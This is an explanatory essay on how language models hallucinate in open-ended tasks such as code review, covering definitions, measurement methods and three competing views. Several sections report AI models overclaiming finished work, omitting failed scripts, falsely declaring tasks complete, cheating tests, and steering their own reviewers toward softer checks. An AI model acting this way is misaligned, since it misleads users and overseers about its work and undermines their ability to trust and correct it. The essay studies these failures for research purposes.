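# Hallucination and usefulness of language models on tasks without clear correctness criteria

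## Open-ended tasks and what can be false in an answer

Researchers call the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, a hallucination when it is fluent but false or unsupported. Much of the research on hallucination uses tasks where the output can be checked against something, such as summarising a news article or answering a factual question with a recorded answer. But people also ask models for judgements that have no answer key, such as whether some code is well written, what is wrong with a screen design, or whether a research proposal should be funded. It is unclear whether models make more up on these tasks, whether newer models do so more or less than older ones, and how useful the resulting judgements are. Answering these questions requires knowing what in such a judgement could be false.

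An open-ended task is one whose result cannot be marked right or wrong with a fixed test or answer key. The artefact is the thing being assessed, such as code, a design or a proposal.

### What a test suite can settle

Programming is a good place to see the boundary, because checkable and open-ended questions come up about the same few lines. This Python function takes a list of readings, each a day and a number, and returns the average for each day:

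```python
def average_by_day(readings):
    totals = {}
    for day, value in readings:
        if day not in totals:
            totals[day] = []
        totals[day].append(value)
    result = {}
    for day in totals:
        result[day] = sum(totals[day]) / len(totals[day])
    return result
```

A programmer can check whether a function works by writing tests. One test might pass in two Monday readings, 2 and 4, and check that the function returns their average, 3. A computer runs this test in a fraction of a second, and anyone who repeats it gets the same result. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon described such problems in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), which calls a problem well structured to the extent that it has "a definite criterion for testing any proposed solution" and a mechanical way to apply it. The same property makes it possible to train a model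 with verifiable rewards, which are training signals that an automatic check computes. For example, the model can earn credit whenever its code passes the tests.

Even in coding, passing a test suite does not prove that code is correct, because the suite covers only the inputs somebody thought of. Kadam (2026), in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies, reports that when researchers extended the tests of HumanEval, a popular coding benchmark, eightyfold, measured pass rates fell by as much as 28.9%. Coding agents, which are models that edit files and run commands on their own, can also pass the tests without doing what the user asked. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents with access to the tests passed them by writing the expected behaviour into a throwaway demo and left the library the user had requested unused or missing.

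Even perfect tests would not show whether the function is well written, because tests compare outputs. Someone could rename every variable to a single letter and copy the same line into five places, and every test would still pass. Correct code is not reliably well written, either. *Benchmarking the Titans* (2026) compares correctness with structural quality across 340 C# solutions from four models and reports a correlation of 0.075, not statistically distinguishable from zero. In *Beyond Functional Correctness*, Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026) ran 65,663 Python programs from 73 models through tools that inspect code without executing it. They found systematic differences between models that pass rates do not capture, most clearly in maintainability, meaning how easily people can understand and change the code.

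Tools like these count style violations, branches and lines. The counts are facts, but concluding from them that code is "well written" takes a further step. Huang and colleagues warn that a short, simple program may just be unfinished. Kadam notes that researchers have questioned the validity of every measure of this kind. In a comparison of 787,562 pairs of human-written and AI-written functions, complexity measures carried little information once the analysis controlled for size. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026) lists what people usually associate with readable code. A tool can compute three of the items (adherence to coding standards, complexity and a maintainability score), and the last is how the code looks to a human reader.

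### Why an answer key may be missing

"No answer key" covers at least four situations, and they differ in whether there is a fact to be found.

Sometimes an answer can be checked, but checking takes so much time or money that people rarely do it. The AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, points out that fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), staff at that evaluation group read agents' code changes by hand to decide whether a project could accept them without substantial extra work, instead of only running the tests, as is usual. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests a rule of thumb that the budget for grading a task over its lifetime should be about what it costs to have a person do the task once. If each grading takes 5% of that, the budget covers about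 twenty.

In other cases, the outcome that would test an answer comes late. Wei's example is a novel diet, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to evaluate. Much of what programmers mean by "hard to maintain" is similar. If the function takes its owners many hours to maintain over the next two years, the warning was right. The outcome will test the warning, though not cleanly, because the hours also depend on who maintains the function and what the owners decide to change.

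Experts may also disagree. SERC's *Well structured versus Ill structured problems*, a university teaching page, describes problems where the disputants hold different assumptions or where values conflict. If two engineers disagree about whether a function will be slow on large inputs, a measurement would settle the dispute, but measurement won't help if they agree about everything the code does and one simply cares more about brevity. In the second case, the only factual question left is how often qualified judges give the same judgement of the same artefact, which is called rater agreement. Rater agreement on code readability is moderate. Buse and Weimer's 2010 study, quoted in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026), found that people agree significantly on what readable code looks like, "but not to an overwhelming extent."

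Finally, the goal may be unclear. Whether the averaging function is well written depends on whether it is for a script that someone will run once and delete or a library that a hundred people will extend. Until someone specifies the purpose, the question has no answer, however much time and expertise people bring to it. Once someone does, it may become one of the other three kinds of question, or even one that a test can settle. In the abstract of *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, Simon calls the boundary between well-structured and ill-structured problems "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization."

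An answer can still be true or false when it is hard to check or can only be checked later. If people disagree about the answer, it can be true or false only when their dispute is about the facts. If the goal is unclear, there is nothing for the answer to get right or wrong until someone specifies the goal. All four problems can affect a single judgment, such as "this code is hard to maintain".

Developers who need a score anyway tend to use a rubric, a written list of criteria that a person or model uses to score an open-ended answer. Often they give the rubric to a judge model, a language model that grades another model's output. This is an inexpensive way to get a score, but it doesn't supply a missing fact, and the score can be a poor stand-in for human opinion. On one benchmark that Kadam cites, models' readability scores correlated with human ratings at 0.25 for Java and 0.02 for Python.

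### What counts as hallucination

People can catch a model hallucinating in a code review even if there is often no fact that makes its verdict true or false, but the standard definitions of hallucination need some adapting to fit this case.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace how the word's meaning has changed. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Researchers on summarisation used it for anything the source document did not support, even if it was true. Later it came to cover factual error in general, and then mistaken beliefs that agents act on, as when an agent tries to click a button that isn't on the page. The same output can therefore count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. For example, a model might be given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked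 where Holmes lives. If it replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address, a summarisation researcher may call that a hallucination, while someone who studies factual questions may not.

Most of the literature distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the given input, from extrinsic ones, which add something the input does not support. Gumaan (2025), in *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models*, defines both using sets. Let I(x) be the set of assertions in the input x and O(y) the set of assertions in the output y. The output is intrinsically hallucinated if some assertion in O(y) is incompatible with I(x), and extrinsically hallucinated if some assertion in O(y) neither follows from I(x) nor can be verified from any accessible source.

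In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) keep the two terms but measure extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data, which separates it from factual error. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is now wrong, but it agrees with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They also exempt controversial statements if something in the training data supports them.

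In research, hallucination roughly means contradicting the given input or asserting something no source supports. The second half of this definition is hard to apply to assessments. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adapts the definition to code review by checking each review comment against the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. A claim counts as grounded only if the diff fully entails it, and one ungrounded claim makes the whole comment a hallucination. This works well for the paper's central example. A change replaces an ordinary function call with an asynchronous one, which lets the program carry on while it waits for the result. The model warns of SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands through user input, but the diff contains no SQL. Compiling or running the code would never expose this error, because it is in the review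 comment.

But no set of lines entails "this is hard to maintain" either. Under a literal reading of the rule, every opinion a model offers is a hallucination, so open-ended tasks would by definition show more hallucination than checkable ones.

Liu and colleagues mark each claim true, false or unknown against a stated reference, and count only false claims as hallucinations. Claims that nobody can evaluate stay unknown. This rightly excludes opinions, but it also excludes some invented evidence. For example, a reviewer might write that "studies show functions like this one have twice as many bugs" when nobody can find such studies. The figure may be unknown rather than false, but a reader still has good reason to object to it.

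The definition that suits assessments lies between the two. A checkable claim is a statement in an answer that someone can test against the artefact, a source, or a record of what the model did. It is unfounded if that evidence contradicts it or does not support it. Hallucination is unfounded content presented as fact, so evaluators should count unfounded claims, not disputed verdicts. It also helps to record whether each unfounded claim is contradicted or only unsupported. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) mark a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, but they note that a gap in support does not by itself make a claim false.

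### A review in six sentences

This table contains six sentences that a model might write when reviewing the averaging function. They consist of a verdict, the reasons for it, claims about the code, and a claim about what the reviewer did.

| | Sentence | Part of the answer | Can it be false? | How one would find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This function is hard to maintain. | Verdict | Not by any agreed standard | Ask several programmers and see how far they agree |
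| 2 | It mixes two jobs, grouping and averaging, that belong apart. | Reason | Partly | Reading the code confirms the two jobs; "belong apart" is a preference |
| 3 | The name `totals` will mislead the next reader. | Reason | Yes, as a prediction | Give the code to new readers and watch |
| 4 | `totals` holds lists of values, not sums. | Claim about the code | Yes, but it is true | Read the fifth and sixth lines |
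| 5 | The function crashes with a division by zero if the list of readings is empty. | Claim about the code | Yes, and it is false | Run it on an empty list |
| 6 | I ran the tests and they all pass. | Claim about the reviewer's actions | Yes | Look for a test run in the log |

Sentence 5 is the most worrying because it is false but sounds like something an experienced reviewer would notice. Averaging code often does fail on empty input, but this function returns an empty dictionary, because with no readings the dictionary stays empty and the second loop never runs. Checking sentence 5 requires following the program through step by step, while checking sentence 4 only requires looking at the code. This difference may matter more generally. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark to the unified definition, tests a dozen models in artificial worlds where the truth is known exactly. The leading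 models make almost no errors about what they directly observe, but they still make errors when they have to work out what will happen next.

Sentence 6 has to be checked against a log, because it makes no claim about code quality and reading the function cannot confirm it. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives a workable rule. The agent ran tests if it called a standard test program, or ran its own script that checks results without altering the project's files. The tests passed if the summary lists passes and no failures. If the log is missing or incomplete, the right label is "unresolved", which is how Yang and colleagues treat claims whose evidence is unavailable. *Agent-Diff* (2026) uses the term "action hallucination" for claiming an action that does not appear in the record. A broader fault is overclaiming, which means reporting work as more complete, careful or successful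 than it was. A reviewer who ran one test out of forty and wrote sentence 6 would be overclaiming, even though the log does show a test run. Yang and colleagues found at least one unfaithful claim in 37.24% of the 435 work reports they sampled from real sessions with coding agents.

The review contains four checkable claims (sentences 4, 5 and 6, and the factual half of sentence 2). If the log shows no test run, two of them are unfounded. The strict entailment rule would have failed five of the six sentences. Sentence 3 is a borderline case. Whether readers will stumble is a factual question, but answering it takes an experiment, and neither the code nor the log contains the answer, so the count excludes it.

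Sentence 5 is false, so a reader who relied on it has lost one reason to accept the verdict in sentence 1. That doesn't make the verdict false, and plenty of programmers might still agree with it. A review can also get every detail right and end in a verdict that no competent programmer would share. Counting unfounded claims will not catch that failure, which concerns how useful the judgement is.

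### Two senses of "rise"

The question "does hallucination rise?" can mean either whether the same model makes more unfounded claims on open-ended tasks than on checkable ones, or whether newer models make more of them than older models on the same tasks. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, another LessWrong post, makes the same distinction for capability. It starts from a rough consensus that models are bad at tasks that are hard to verify. It treats whether they are improving as a separate question and explores it by giving one research-reproduction task to 12 models from a span of three years.

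Whether hallucination is rising can depend on what is compared. In an invented example, an older model makes 4 unfounded claims per hundred on checkable tasks and 12 on open-ended ones, while its successor makes 1 and 6. Both models do worse on open-ended tasks, but the newer model does better than the older one on both kinds. The gap between the two kinds of task shrank from 8 to 5 points if measured as a difference, but doubled from 3 to 6 if measured as a ratio. Someone who reports only that "the gap is widening" could leave readers believing that new models hallucinate more.

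Counting hallucinations per answer instead of per claim can also raise the measured rate by itself. Gumaan defines hallucination risk as the probability that an output contains at least one hallucination. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being unfounded, an answer with 6 claims has about an 11% chance of containing an unfounded one, and an answer with 40 claims has about a 55% chance. Assessments tend to be longer than factual answers, so their rate per answer could be much higher even if each claim were no more likely to be unfounded.

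## Three views on whether models make more up

People who study or use language models hold roughly three views on whether the models make more up on open-ended tasks. The weak-checking view is that models make more up, and oversell their work more, wherever nobody can easily check it. The ordinary-error view is that models are less skilled at open-ended tasks but are steadily improving, and that what looks like invention is the kind of mistake anyone makes at the limit of their ability. The indifference view is that a judgement isn't true or false, so a hallucination rate for judgements means little, and researchers should instead measure whether a model's statements depend on the truth at all.

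### The weak-checking view

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues for this view in detail in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). He draws mainly on his own work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. His central claim is that models are improving faster at producing work that looks good than at producing work that is good, especially where the work is hard to check.

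Most of his examples involve overclaiming. When he gave Opus 4.5 a large task with loose instructions, it regularly left parts undone and reported that it had finished. Its reports often gave a long list of completed steps, sometimes with check marks, and left out or played down what was missing. It tended to skip the tricky parts, where a gap would not be obvious.

In one case Greenblatt asked the model to convert a project to asynchronous code. It wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the project using the old ones. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. The model's summary described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

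That summary is misleading, but the old versions did remain, so an evaluator counting unfounded claims might find none in it. Greenblatt writes that he hasn't seen Anthropic's models lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way", and much of what he objects to is omission and emphasis. There are exceptions. For example, to stop Opus 4.5 from quitting early, he set up his software so that the model could finish only by outputting a sentence declaring that it had completed the task and a checklist. The model sometimes output this sentence when it was false.

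Having a second model review the work helped, but not enough. Greenblatt found that reviewing models sometimes wrongly judged a run successful because of its write-up, occasionally even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating involved. When a working model launched its own reviewer, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a softer review. Reviewers' assessments could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs that cheated got less done but looked better. Scoring open-ended work with a judge model has the same problem if the judge relies on the write-up.

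Greenblatt calls the broader pattern apparent-success-seeking. Across many kinds of task, a model behaves as though it aimed to look successful, possibly at the expense of other aims. He guesses that training left models with a jumble of habits that scored well, rather than a single deliberate goal, partly because developers graded hard-to-check tasks poorly. He describes a related failing on tasks that are very hard to check, above all conceptual writing, where models "barely try at all" and often seem to be "just bullshitting". He suspects this failing has partly separate causes.

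He says his evidence is mostly his own experience, with some influence from what others have told him. He often runs agents for long periods without supervision, on very hard tasks that are unlike typical software work, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see these problems much less. He gives few rates and no measured comparison with equally hard tasks that are easy to check. His account is good evidence that these failures happen, but it can't show how much more often they happen on open-ended tasks.

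The missing comparison matters because difficulty might explain everything Greenblatt saw. His worst cases were hard to check, but they were also long, unusual and close to the limit of what the models could do. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from developers' own reports on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing the task in 29% of samples. Coding tasks with tests are among the easiest to check, so models can cheat and overclaim at high rates even when their work is easy to check. Greenblatt concedes that in many of his examples, it is unclear how much of the problem was a lack of ability and how much was the model not really trying to do what he had asked.

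He would reply by pointing to what happens when someone asks the models about their work. People who fail at a task because it is too hard for them often can't say where they went wrong, but these models often could immediately. In one case, a model set up some new computers with a script that printed error messages, and it reported only that the job was done. After Greenblatt noticed that the machines didn't work, it turned out that the model already had the information that the script had failed. In another, a model built a dataset of questions that gave away part of their answers. It showed a neat sample without comment, then identified the flaw as soon as he asked whether there were any issues.

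The script is hard to explain by a lack of skill. The dataset is weaker evidence, because asking about issues hints that there are some. Greenblatt mentions a model that took such a request as a hint and kept asking him where the problem was, though there was none. Measuring the effect of the question itself would require asking the same question about flawless work.

### Honest errors that mislead

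It may not matter much to the reader of an assessment whether a false claim came from a bad habit or an honest mistake. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that honest errors on open-ended tasks can mislead as badly as deliberate ones. They examine a plan to have AI agents do much of the research on whether future AI systems are safe, and ask what could go wrong even if the agents don't sabotage the work.

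The term "fuzzy tasks" roughly means open-ended tasks, and some of these are easy to supervise. For example, nobody can write down exactly what makes an image a picture of a bus, but people are good at judging whether it is one. The dangerous fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about a model not yet deployed.

On these tasks, reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Suppose a draft contains ten arithmetic slips and ten unjustified generalisations, and reviewers catch nine of the slips but only one of the generalisations. Correcting those halves the number of errors, but nine of the ten that remain are unjustified generalisations. If developers also train the model on the reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid slips but gets little correction on generalisations. It ends up producing errors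 that people miss, even though nothing in it aims to deceive them.

Bowkis and colleagues add that agents may make mistakes unlike human ones, so reviewers won't think to look for them. Their example is an agent that names a test file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals to the model that it is being tested.

Errors can also be correlated. If ten papers each have a one in ten chance of being wrong and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they can only be wrong through a shared assumption, the chance is one in ten. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so ten favourable reviews from them may provide little more evidence than one.

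Bowkis and colleagues accept the objection that human experts make systematic errors too, and science progresses anyway. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible aether until later experiments and theory corrected them. But safety research may not get the chance to correct itself, they argue, because a developer could deploy a dangerous system based on a mistaken assessment before anyone finds the mistake. That argument is specific to their field. A team that accepts a bad verdict on its code will usually find out over the following months, without serious harm. But the uneven filtering could happen anywhere that reviewers have blind spots, and it gives the weak-checking view a mechanism that doesn't depend on models cutting corners. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many of these errors are currently relatively easy to catch.

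### The ordinary-error view

On the ordinary-error view, none of this needs a special explanation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that hallucinations "originate simply as errors in binary classification", meaning failures to sort correct statements from incorrect ones. Similarly, a doctor who can't tell two rashes apart will sometimes name the wrong one, and we wouldn't normally call that fabrication. Kalai and colleagues also argue that training rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty, which is closer to the weak-checking view.

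If hallucinations are ordinary errors, they should be most common where the reasoning is hardest. The HalluWorld results fit this, since the leading models' remaining errors were mostly about what would happen next. Assessments require many predictions of this kind, such as whether users will overlook a button. Models could then make more unfounded claims on open-ended tasks simply because those tasks require more inference.

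The errors should also become rarer as models become more capable. Greenblatt's comparison of two models gives this some support. Opus 4.5 had a context window (the amount of text a model can handle at once) of 200,000 tokens, or word fragments, and tended to abandon tasks as it approached that limit. Opus 4.6 had a window of a million tokens and left tasks badly incomplete much less often. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the larger window and thinks the underlying tendency changed only moderately. He also saw far more brazen cheating from Opus 4.6, but around the same time he had started giving his models tasks that seem to encourage it, which makes the two models harder to compare.

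He also expects considerable improvement within a year, by April 2027. He gave about a 70% chance that these problems would by then be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the top few obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that they would be almost entirely gone. Both forecasts concern tasks as hard for the models of that time as his were for Opus 4.6. But he thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, automatic checks don't help, and checking an answer is not much easier than producing one. Many open-ended tasks fit that description.

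So people who hold the ordinary-error view need a reason to expect progress there too. The usual reason is that skill transfers, so models trained on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks should also get better at tasks nobody can check. Bowkis and colleagues associate this suggestion with a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Models already write well, although no test suite can grade an essay.

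Bowkis and colleagues think that writing is a poor example of skill transferring from checkable tasks to hard-to-judge ones. People can judge writing reliably enough to train on, so models may write well because developers trained them on human ratings of similar text, without any such transfer. And if nobody can evaluate performance on a task, nobody can directly measure whether skill has transferred to it. This is a good argument against assuming that transfer happens, but it doesn't show that transfer fails. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing for transfer on research problems that people solved too recently for the solutions to be in the model's training data.

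A more direct objection to the ordinary-error view is that the errors mostly go in one direction. If models were merely imprecise, they would understate the quality of their work about as often as they overstate it. But Greenblatt says he virtually never sees a model volunteer that it may have done a poor job, while he often sees one play down a real problem. A defender of the view could answer that overconfidence is an ordinary error too, and that people are prone to it without being dishonest. That is plausible when a model misjudges the quality of its own design, but less so when its report omits an error message it has just printed.

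### The indifference view

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew the distinction behind the third view in his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*. Liars have to keep track of the truth to steer people away from it, whereas bullshitters don't care whether what they say is true. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes a passage in which Frankfurt notes that bullshit "need not be false" and that bullshitters may not be trying to deceive anyone about the facts, though they do misrepresent what they are up to. For example, a student who hasn't done the reading might say something true in a seminar, but would have said it just as readily if it were false.

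Three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, applied this account to chatbots in 2024. They distinguish hard bullshit, which involves an intention to mislead people about what one is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to the truth. They argue that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit, even when its output is true and whether or not it has intentions. Without intentions, it doesn't intend to convey truths. Any intentions it does have come from being designed to produce convincing, human-like text, which is often true only because what people write is often true.

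*The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the indifference to the process rather than the speaker. Any process rewarded for seeming convincing, regardless of accuracy, meets the definition, so there can be "bullshit without bullshitter". This version avoids the question of whether a chatbot can care about anything. It also implies that the same model could be indifferent to truth in its design critiques but not in its code. Accuracy affects the reward when a model is rewarded for code that passes tests, at least to the extent that the tests check it, but may not when the reward depends on whether a rater likes a critique.

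This view is appealing for assessments because it seems to apply directly to the verdict. Suppose a model writes "this function is hard to maintain" because code reviews usually contain a sentence like that. Nobody can show the verdict is false, but it is worthless if the model would have written the same thing about any function.

Times Higher Education's *ChatGPT is not bullshit* objects that the argument misunderstands both the technology and Frankfurt, whose project was a moral one. The blogger Hilarius Bookbinder, in *Hallucination, bullshit, confabulation*, argues that model errors are too orderly to be bullshit. When he asked the chatbot Grok about "13 monkeys in a blender", a phrase he had invented, it explained the phrase as dark humour and cited a Reddit post and a page on a fiction site, neither of which he could find. He compares this to confabulation, in which people with severe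 amnesia fill gaps in their memory with invented events they sincerely believe happened. The comparison is apt, but orderliness doesn't rule out bullshit. He pictures a bullshitter as someone reading out random sentences in a library, but the bluffing student's contributions have to be orderly to be convincing.

### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, turn indifference into a number by comparing what a model asserts with the probability it gives to the same statement when they ask separately. They estimate that probability, p, from the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. The claim, y, is 1 if the model asserts the statement to a user and 0 if it denies it. Their Bullshit Index is

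BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, the correlation is 0.99 and the index is 0.01. If it asserts the first and last and denies the middle two, the correlation is zero and the index is 1. A model that systematically asserted what it rated unlikely would also score 0.01, because a liar keeps track of the truth as closely as an honest speaker does.

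"Machine Bullshit" compares small Llama models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that rewards answers people rate highly. In a simulated shop, a customer wants a product with a certain feature, and the assistant has a table that shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves the entry blank. After RLHF, the share of Llama-3-8b's answers claiming that the product had the feature rose from 20.9% to 84.5% when the entry was blank, and from 11.8% to 67.9% when the table showed that the feature was missing. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285.

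This result is hard to explain on the ordinary-error view. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model less committed to reporting the facts, rather than more confused about them. The increase was also significantly larger where the table was blank, which fits the weak-checking view, although a product feature is still a matter of fact, not judgement. The experiment shows what rewarding immediate customer satisfaction can do, but it doesn't show how today's leading models behave, because the models tested were small and are now old, and were trained with that particular reward.

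The index needs no answer key, so in principle it could apply to a verdict. But a 70% probability that the function is "hard to maintain" has no clear meaning if nobody has specified what the function is for. The index is also undefined for a model that asserts everything, because a correlation needs variation, even though asserting everything is clearly a case of indifference. And a model that sincerely reports bad judgements gets an excellent score.

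The claim that a hallucination rate means little for judgements also goes too far, because verdicts usually come with some checkable claims, like the false one about division by zero in the review of the averaging function. Someone who holds the indifference view can accept this and still reply that the count misses too much. In the shop, Liang and colleagues also measured how different kinds of misleading language affected the value customers got from their decisions. After RLHF, the most harmful kind was paltering, using true statements to mislead, as in Greenblatt's "additive approach". Its estimated effect was −0.89, against −0.53 for unverified claims. A model can also lower its count of unfounded claims by being vague. When Liang and colleagues tested five models on political topics, phrases such as "many experts say" were the most common fault.

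But paltering and vagueness are hard to score. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label their categories of misleading language, agreement among raters ranged from 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A judge model matched the majority label 70% to 90% of the time, but the majority label is an unreliable standard when raters agree so little. People who want to replace hallucination counts with labels like these would be swapping a question that often has an answer for one that raters can barely agree on.

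### Guesses, lies or confabulations

Scott Alexander's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (Astral Codex Ten, March 2026) continues the argument over terminology. It compares a model to a student who knows nothing about the cotton gin but writes an essay about it anyway, citing an invented historian. Even a one-in-a-million chance of being right is better than leaving the page blank, he argues, and only embarrassment stops most students from guessing. Models have no such embarrassment, and their training rewards guessing. On this account, models sometimes decline to make things up only because companies train them further to do it less.

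Alexander had planned to call these statements lies because researchers see internal activity associated with deception while a model is hallucinating. Friends persuaded him not to. The model is giving its best guess, even though that guess is very unlikely to be right, rather than hiding a better answer as a liar would.

Commenters on Astral Codex Ten questioned whether models "know" that they are guessing. One pointed to studies in which people's brain activity differed between true and false memories even though they endorsed both equally. A model might likewise have an internal signal of doubt that never affects what it writes. The same commenter preferred the term "confabulation" and disputed that training leaves wrong guesses unpunished, since it penalises them like any other bad prediction.

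The choice of word affects which remedies seem promising. If a model is guessing and has a usable signal of how likely it is to be right, developers could train it to report that signal or abstain. If it is confabulating, researchers may be able to detect an internal difference that the model can't report. If it is bullshitting, developers would have to change what they reward.

The most useful comparison for open-ended tasks may be a commenter's recollection of how fellow students handled essay questions they couldn't answer. They wrote a mixture of guesses, generalities and loosely related facts, arranged to look like an answer, and called it bullshitting. It worked because a reasonably organised paper with enough roughly correct points would usually pass. "Guess" describes the invented historian well, since there is a fact to get right or wrong, but it fits the essay as a whole less well,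 because a grader who passes it isn't checking it against a single right answer.

### Where the views part

The three views differ on four points.

| | Weak-checking view | Ordinary-error view | Indifference view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone measure false content in a judgement? | Yes, but counts miss omissions, and write-ups can mislead judge models | Yes, as with any other mistake | Only in the supporting claims; the verdict needs a different measure |
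| What does training reward? | Looking successful, wherever graders can't tell the difference | Being right on checkable tasks, with skill that carries over to others | Convincing people, whether or not the answer is right |
| Are unfounded claims commoner in open-ended answers? | Yes, because checking is weak | Perhaps, to the extent that the tasks are harder | The rate may go either way, since a vague answer contains few claims |
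| Is usefulness catching up? | More slowly than the appearance of usefulness | Yes, steadily | A falling hallucination rate wouldn't show it |

If someone found that unfounded claims were twice as common in open-ended answers, the result would be consistent with both the weak-checking view and the ordinary-error view. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to compare tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how easily anyone can check them.

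The views also overlap more than the table shows. Greenblatt expects rapid progress on problems that are easy to notice and measure, which fits the ordinary-error view, but he doubts that commercial pressure alone will fix the rest. His account of conceptual writing is close to the indifference view. Someone could think, without contradiction, that models make ordinary mistakes in code, oversell their work on long projects and bluff when asked for an opinion.

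## Measuring hallucination without an answer key

Deciding between these views requires measuring the rate of false content in open-ended answers, which have no answer key. Researchers use four main methods. They check an answer's claims one by one, compare several answers from the same model, vary the information the model is given about the artefact's author and see whether its verdict changes, or ask a judge model or a person to label the answer. These methods measure different things, so a model can score well on one and poorly on another.

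### Checking claim by claim

For long answers, the usual method is to split the answer into short claims and test each against a source. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, gave this its standard form. An answer's score is

score = (claims the source supports) / (all claims in the answer)

and a model's score is the average over the questions it doesn't decline. The unfounded share is one minus the score. Min and colleagues asked three chatbots for biographies of 183 people and paid annotators to check the claims against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. Splitting mattered, because about 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

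Min and colleagues chose biographies because the method suits them. The formula assumes that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. A code review violates at least the second assumption, since a security hole matters more than a badly named variable. Opinions are a problem even in biographies, and an assessment can consist largely of them. When Min and colleagues examined 30 unsupported claims in biographies from Perplexity, a chatbot that searches the web, five were subjective, such as praise for an actor that it had copied from a journalist.

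Later versions of the method can handle more kinds of text. SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) rewrites each claim so that it makes sense by itself, then checks it against Google results instead of Wikipedia. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) object that SAFE still extracts everything, including opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Their method, *VERISCORE*, extracts only claims that someone could plausibly prove true or false, and ignores advice, fiction and opinion. By their count, GPT-4 makes about 2.1 such claims per sentence in biographies and 0.03 in short stories.

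This is close to what an assessment needs, because it counts the checkable claims and leaves out the verdict. But splitting the text into claims loses some of the reasons. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. Splitting that sentence into smaller facts loses the connection it asserts. Reviews contain many such connections. "This will be slow because it builds a list for every day" contains a fact about the list and a prediction about speed, and a checker could confirm the fact without testing whether building the lists causes the slowness.

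Simple statements can mostly be split into separate claims accurately. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers compared 410 extracted claims with the original answers and found one factual discrepancy and three omissions. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, points out that splitting a text can preserve its truth and still lose what it implies. Greenblatt's "additive approach" summary would pass a claim-by-claim check because the check would miss what the summary implies.

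### What "unsupported" means

A claim can fail the check without being false. Annotators for Song and colleagues compared 320 claims with search results, which supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3%, and were inconclusive for the rest. Song and colleagues then merged "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one unsupported category, as is common, so most of the claims their method counts against a model are inconclusive.

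Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, measured how often the claim checker VeriScore is wrong. Two of them labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's labels. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. If a checker with that accuracy rejects 30 claims out of 100, about 20 of the 30 are unfounded, as are about 2 of the 70 it accepts. So a reported rate of 30% unfounded claims would correspond to a true rate of about 22%.

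The choice of source matters even more. Amatya and colleagues compared five training methods meant to make models more factual. When they checked biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the supported share fell by about twenty points and the ranking of the models changed. Switching the source changed the scores more than any of the training methods did.

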